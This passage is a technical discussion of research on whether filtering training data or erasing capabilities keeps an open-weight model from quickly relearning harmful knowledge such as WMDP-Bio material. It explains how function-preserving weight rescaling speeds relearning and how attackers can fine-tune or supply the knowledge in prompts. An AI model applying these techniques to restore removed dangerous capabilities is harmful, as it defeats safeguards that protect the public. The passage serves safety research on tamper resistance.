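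The size of the effect is easy to calculate for that network, f = uv. With target y and half the squared error as the loss, gradient flow changes the output at the rate

(u² + v²)(y − uv).

At u = v = 1, the first factor, u² + v², is 2. Multiplying u by 4 and dividing v by 4 leaves the output at 1 but raises the factor to 16.06, so the output changes about eight times as fast. The speedup lasts because gradient flow conserves u² − v², which keeps the weights unbalanced.

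Rosati, Carbo and colleagues express this as a change in learning rates. Training the rescaled network is equivalent to training the original with a rate 16 times lower for u and 16 times higher for v. In a large network, rescaling can speed up some weights and slow down others. Choosing a different learning rate for the whole network could reproduce the effect only if rescaling changed every rate by the same factor.

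### Why missing information does not guarantee slow recovery

They measure information by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For filtering, they measure it between the excluded documents and the final weights, and it is zero if the documents play no part in training. For methods that erase a capability, they measure it between the model's outputs and the correct answers, and zero means that nobody could recover the answers from the outputs by any means.

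Rescaling a network without changing its function changes neither quantity, so a guarantee based only on information can't exceed the number of steps the fastest rescaled version needs. Even that version could still be slow, since this argument alone doesn't rule it out.

A second argument shows that this is not true in general. Suppose the input x is 1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model outputs ax. At a = 0 the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², so a single gradient step of size 1 brings a to 1 and makes the model perfect. Filtered training that never changed a could also have produced the model at a = 0. Therefore, a guarantee that applies to every model whose output contains no information about the answer cannot ensure that fine-tuning takes more than one step.

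A model whose outputs carry equally little information may also never recover. If the model instead outputs abx, its outputs are zero both when a = 0 and b = 1 and when a = b = 0. From the first setting, one step of size 1 again makes the model perfect. From the second, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights, just as with a dead neuron, although anyone who holds the weights can change them by other means. The outputs are equally uninformative in both cases, so the difference in speed must come from how the outputs respond to changes in the weights.

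Filtering can leave the useful parts of a skill in place because other data supply them. In the example, the model already receives x and only needs to pass it on. Similarly, a language model without weapons knowledge has still learned a great deal of ordinary biology. Even if the model contains no information about the excluded documents, that doesn't limit how much the biology can help.

The order of training also affects how quickly a model can relearn harmful material. For example, suppose a model's output is a single weight, which starts at zero and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1. The model sees one harmful example, with a label of 1 or −1, and 20 harmless ones with a label of 0. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.1 or −0.1. If it comes first, the weight ends at about 0.012 or −0.012. The sign reveals the label in both cases, so the information is the same,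 but the smaller weight is further from the harmful answer and takes slightly longer to retrain. In tests on a language model with 160 million parameters, recovery also tended to be faster when the relevant material had appeared later in training.

An experiment on a small language model supports the argument about rescaling. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues taught the model to sort news articles and then erased its ability to distinguish two of the categories. In one run, the model relearned the distinction in 280 steps, but a rescaled version with identical outputs took 25. Both versions did best at the highest of the three learning rates tried, so even higher rates might have narrowed the gap.

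A pre-trained model that had never learned the categories needed about 75 steps to learn them, while a model whose knowledge of them had been erased needed an average of 252. The comparison is imperfect, because the first model was also much worse at the categories that the second had kept.

### The test on the filtered model

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also tested the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained both on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, then tested them on another 100 questions. The table gives averages over three runs. Each rescaling left the model's outputs unchanged.

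| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to train faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to train more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The step counts are medians. After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling also made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one, although the unfiltered model had seen all the dangerous text. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the weights happened to represent the model.

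The results don't fully support that conclusion. Accuracy on training questions partly measures how well the model remembers answers it has just seen. On new questions, rescaling closed about 60% of the gap but left the filtered model six points behind. Results on new questions varied by two to five points between runs, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. The step counts are also imprecise, because the researchers checked accuracy only every 25 steps.

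More importantly, they never tried to speed up the unfiltered model. By their own theorem, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model. If rescaling speeds up both, filtering may still slow recovery.

They also used a single learning rate and plain SGD, whereas most people fine-tune language models with Adam. Adam moves every weight by roughly the same amount, so how fast the two-weight network's output changes depends on |u| + |v|. With Adam, the rescaling that gave an eightfold speed-up gives only about a twofold one. The benefit for a large model trained with Adam could be smaller too, but these results don't show whether it is.

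The tests in *Deep Ignorance* ran for about 34 times as many steps and trained the models on scientific text instead of exam questions. Training on exam questions can teach a model how to handle the test, while training on papers requires it to learn the facts. A difference in learning speed matters most early in training, so it does not obviously explain a gap that remained after 10,000 steps, though it could explain part of it if the filtered models learned slowly throughout. Repeating the long test with rescaled versions of both models would show how much of the gap remains.

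O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In an autumn post that does not mention the rescaling test, O'Brien (2026) says filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them or supply the knowledge in a prompt. O'Brien worries that *Deep Ignorance* was "too rosy" and should have put more weight on this failure. When writing it in 2025, O'Brien assumed that a model would be little help to someone who could already find the information, but AI agents that do much of the work have weakened that assumption.

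The short test therefore shows that recovery time on one version of a model does not reliably measure the model's resistance, but not that filtering is useless. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say in their discussion that filtering and erasure can slow an attack, and that their theorem concerns only what missing information can guarantee by itself.

### What a guarantee would have to bound

A guarantee has to limit how much progress an attacker can make. If no permitted training step can lower the loss on the harmful task by more than δ, then going from a loss of ℓ₀ to a loss of ε takes at least

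(ℓ₀ − ε)/δ

steps. The difficulty is in proving a small δ. For small gradient steps, the reduction is about η‖∇ℓ‖², which depends on the learning rate, the current errors and how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. The limit has to hold everywhere the attack can lead, because training changes the gradients. Measuring them once, at release, is not enough.

The limit also has to cover every optimiser and step size the attacker might choose, and the fastest version of the network that the attacker can easily reach. No useful limit exists for f = uv. With a target of 2 and a step size of 1/(u² + v²), one step takes f from 1 to 2.25 in the balanced network and to about 2.004 in the rescaled one. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove a bound for more general models, but it gives a number of steps that is enough for the attacker to succeed, whereas a defender needs a number below which the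 attacker must fail.

Even a proven minimum number of fine-tuning steps would need to be converted into total computation, including any preparation before training starts, because Rosati, Zeng and colleagues showed that an attacker can converge faster by using a larger model. The guarantee would also have to state how much harmful data the attacker has. It would cover only training, so it would not apply to a user who puts the missing knowledge in the prompt.
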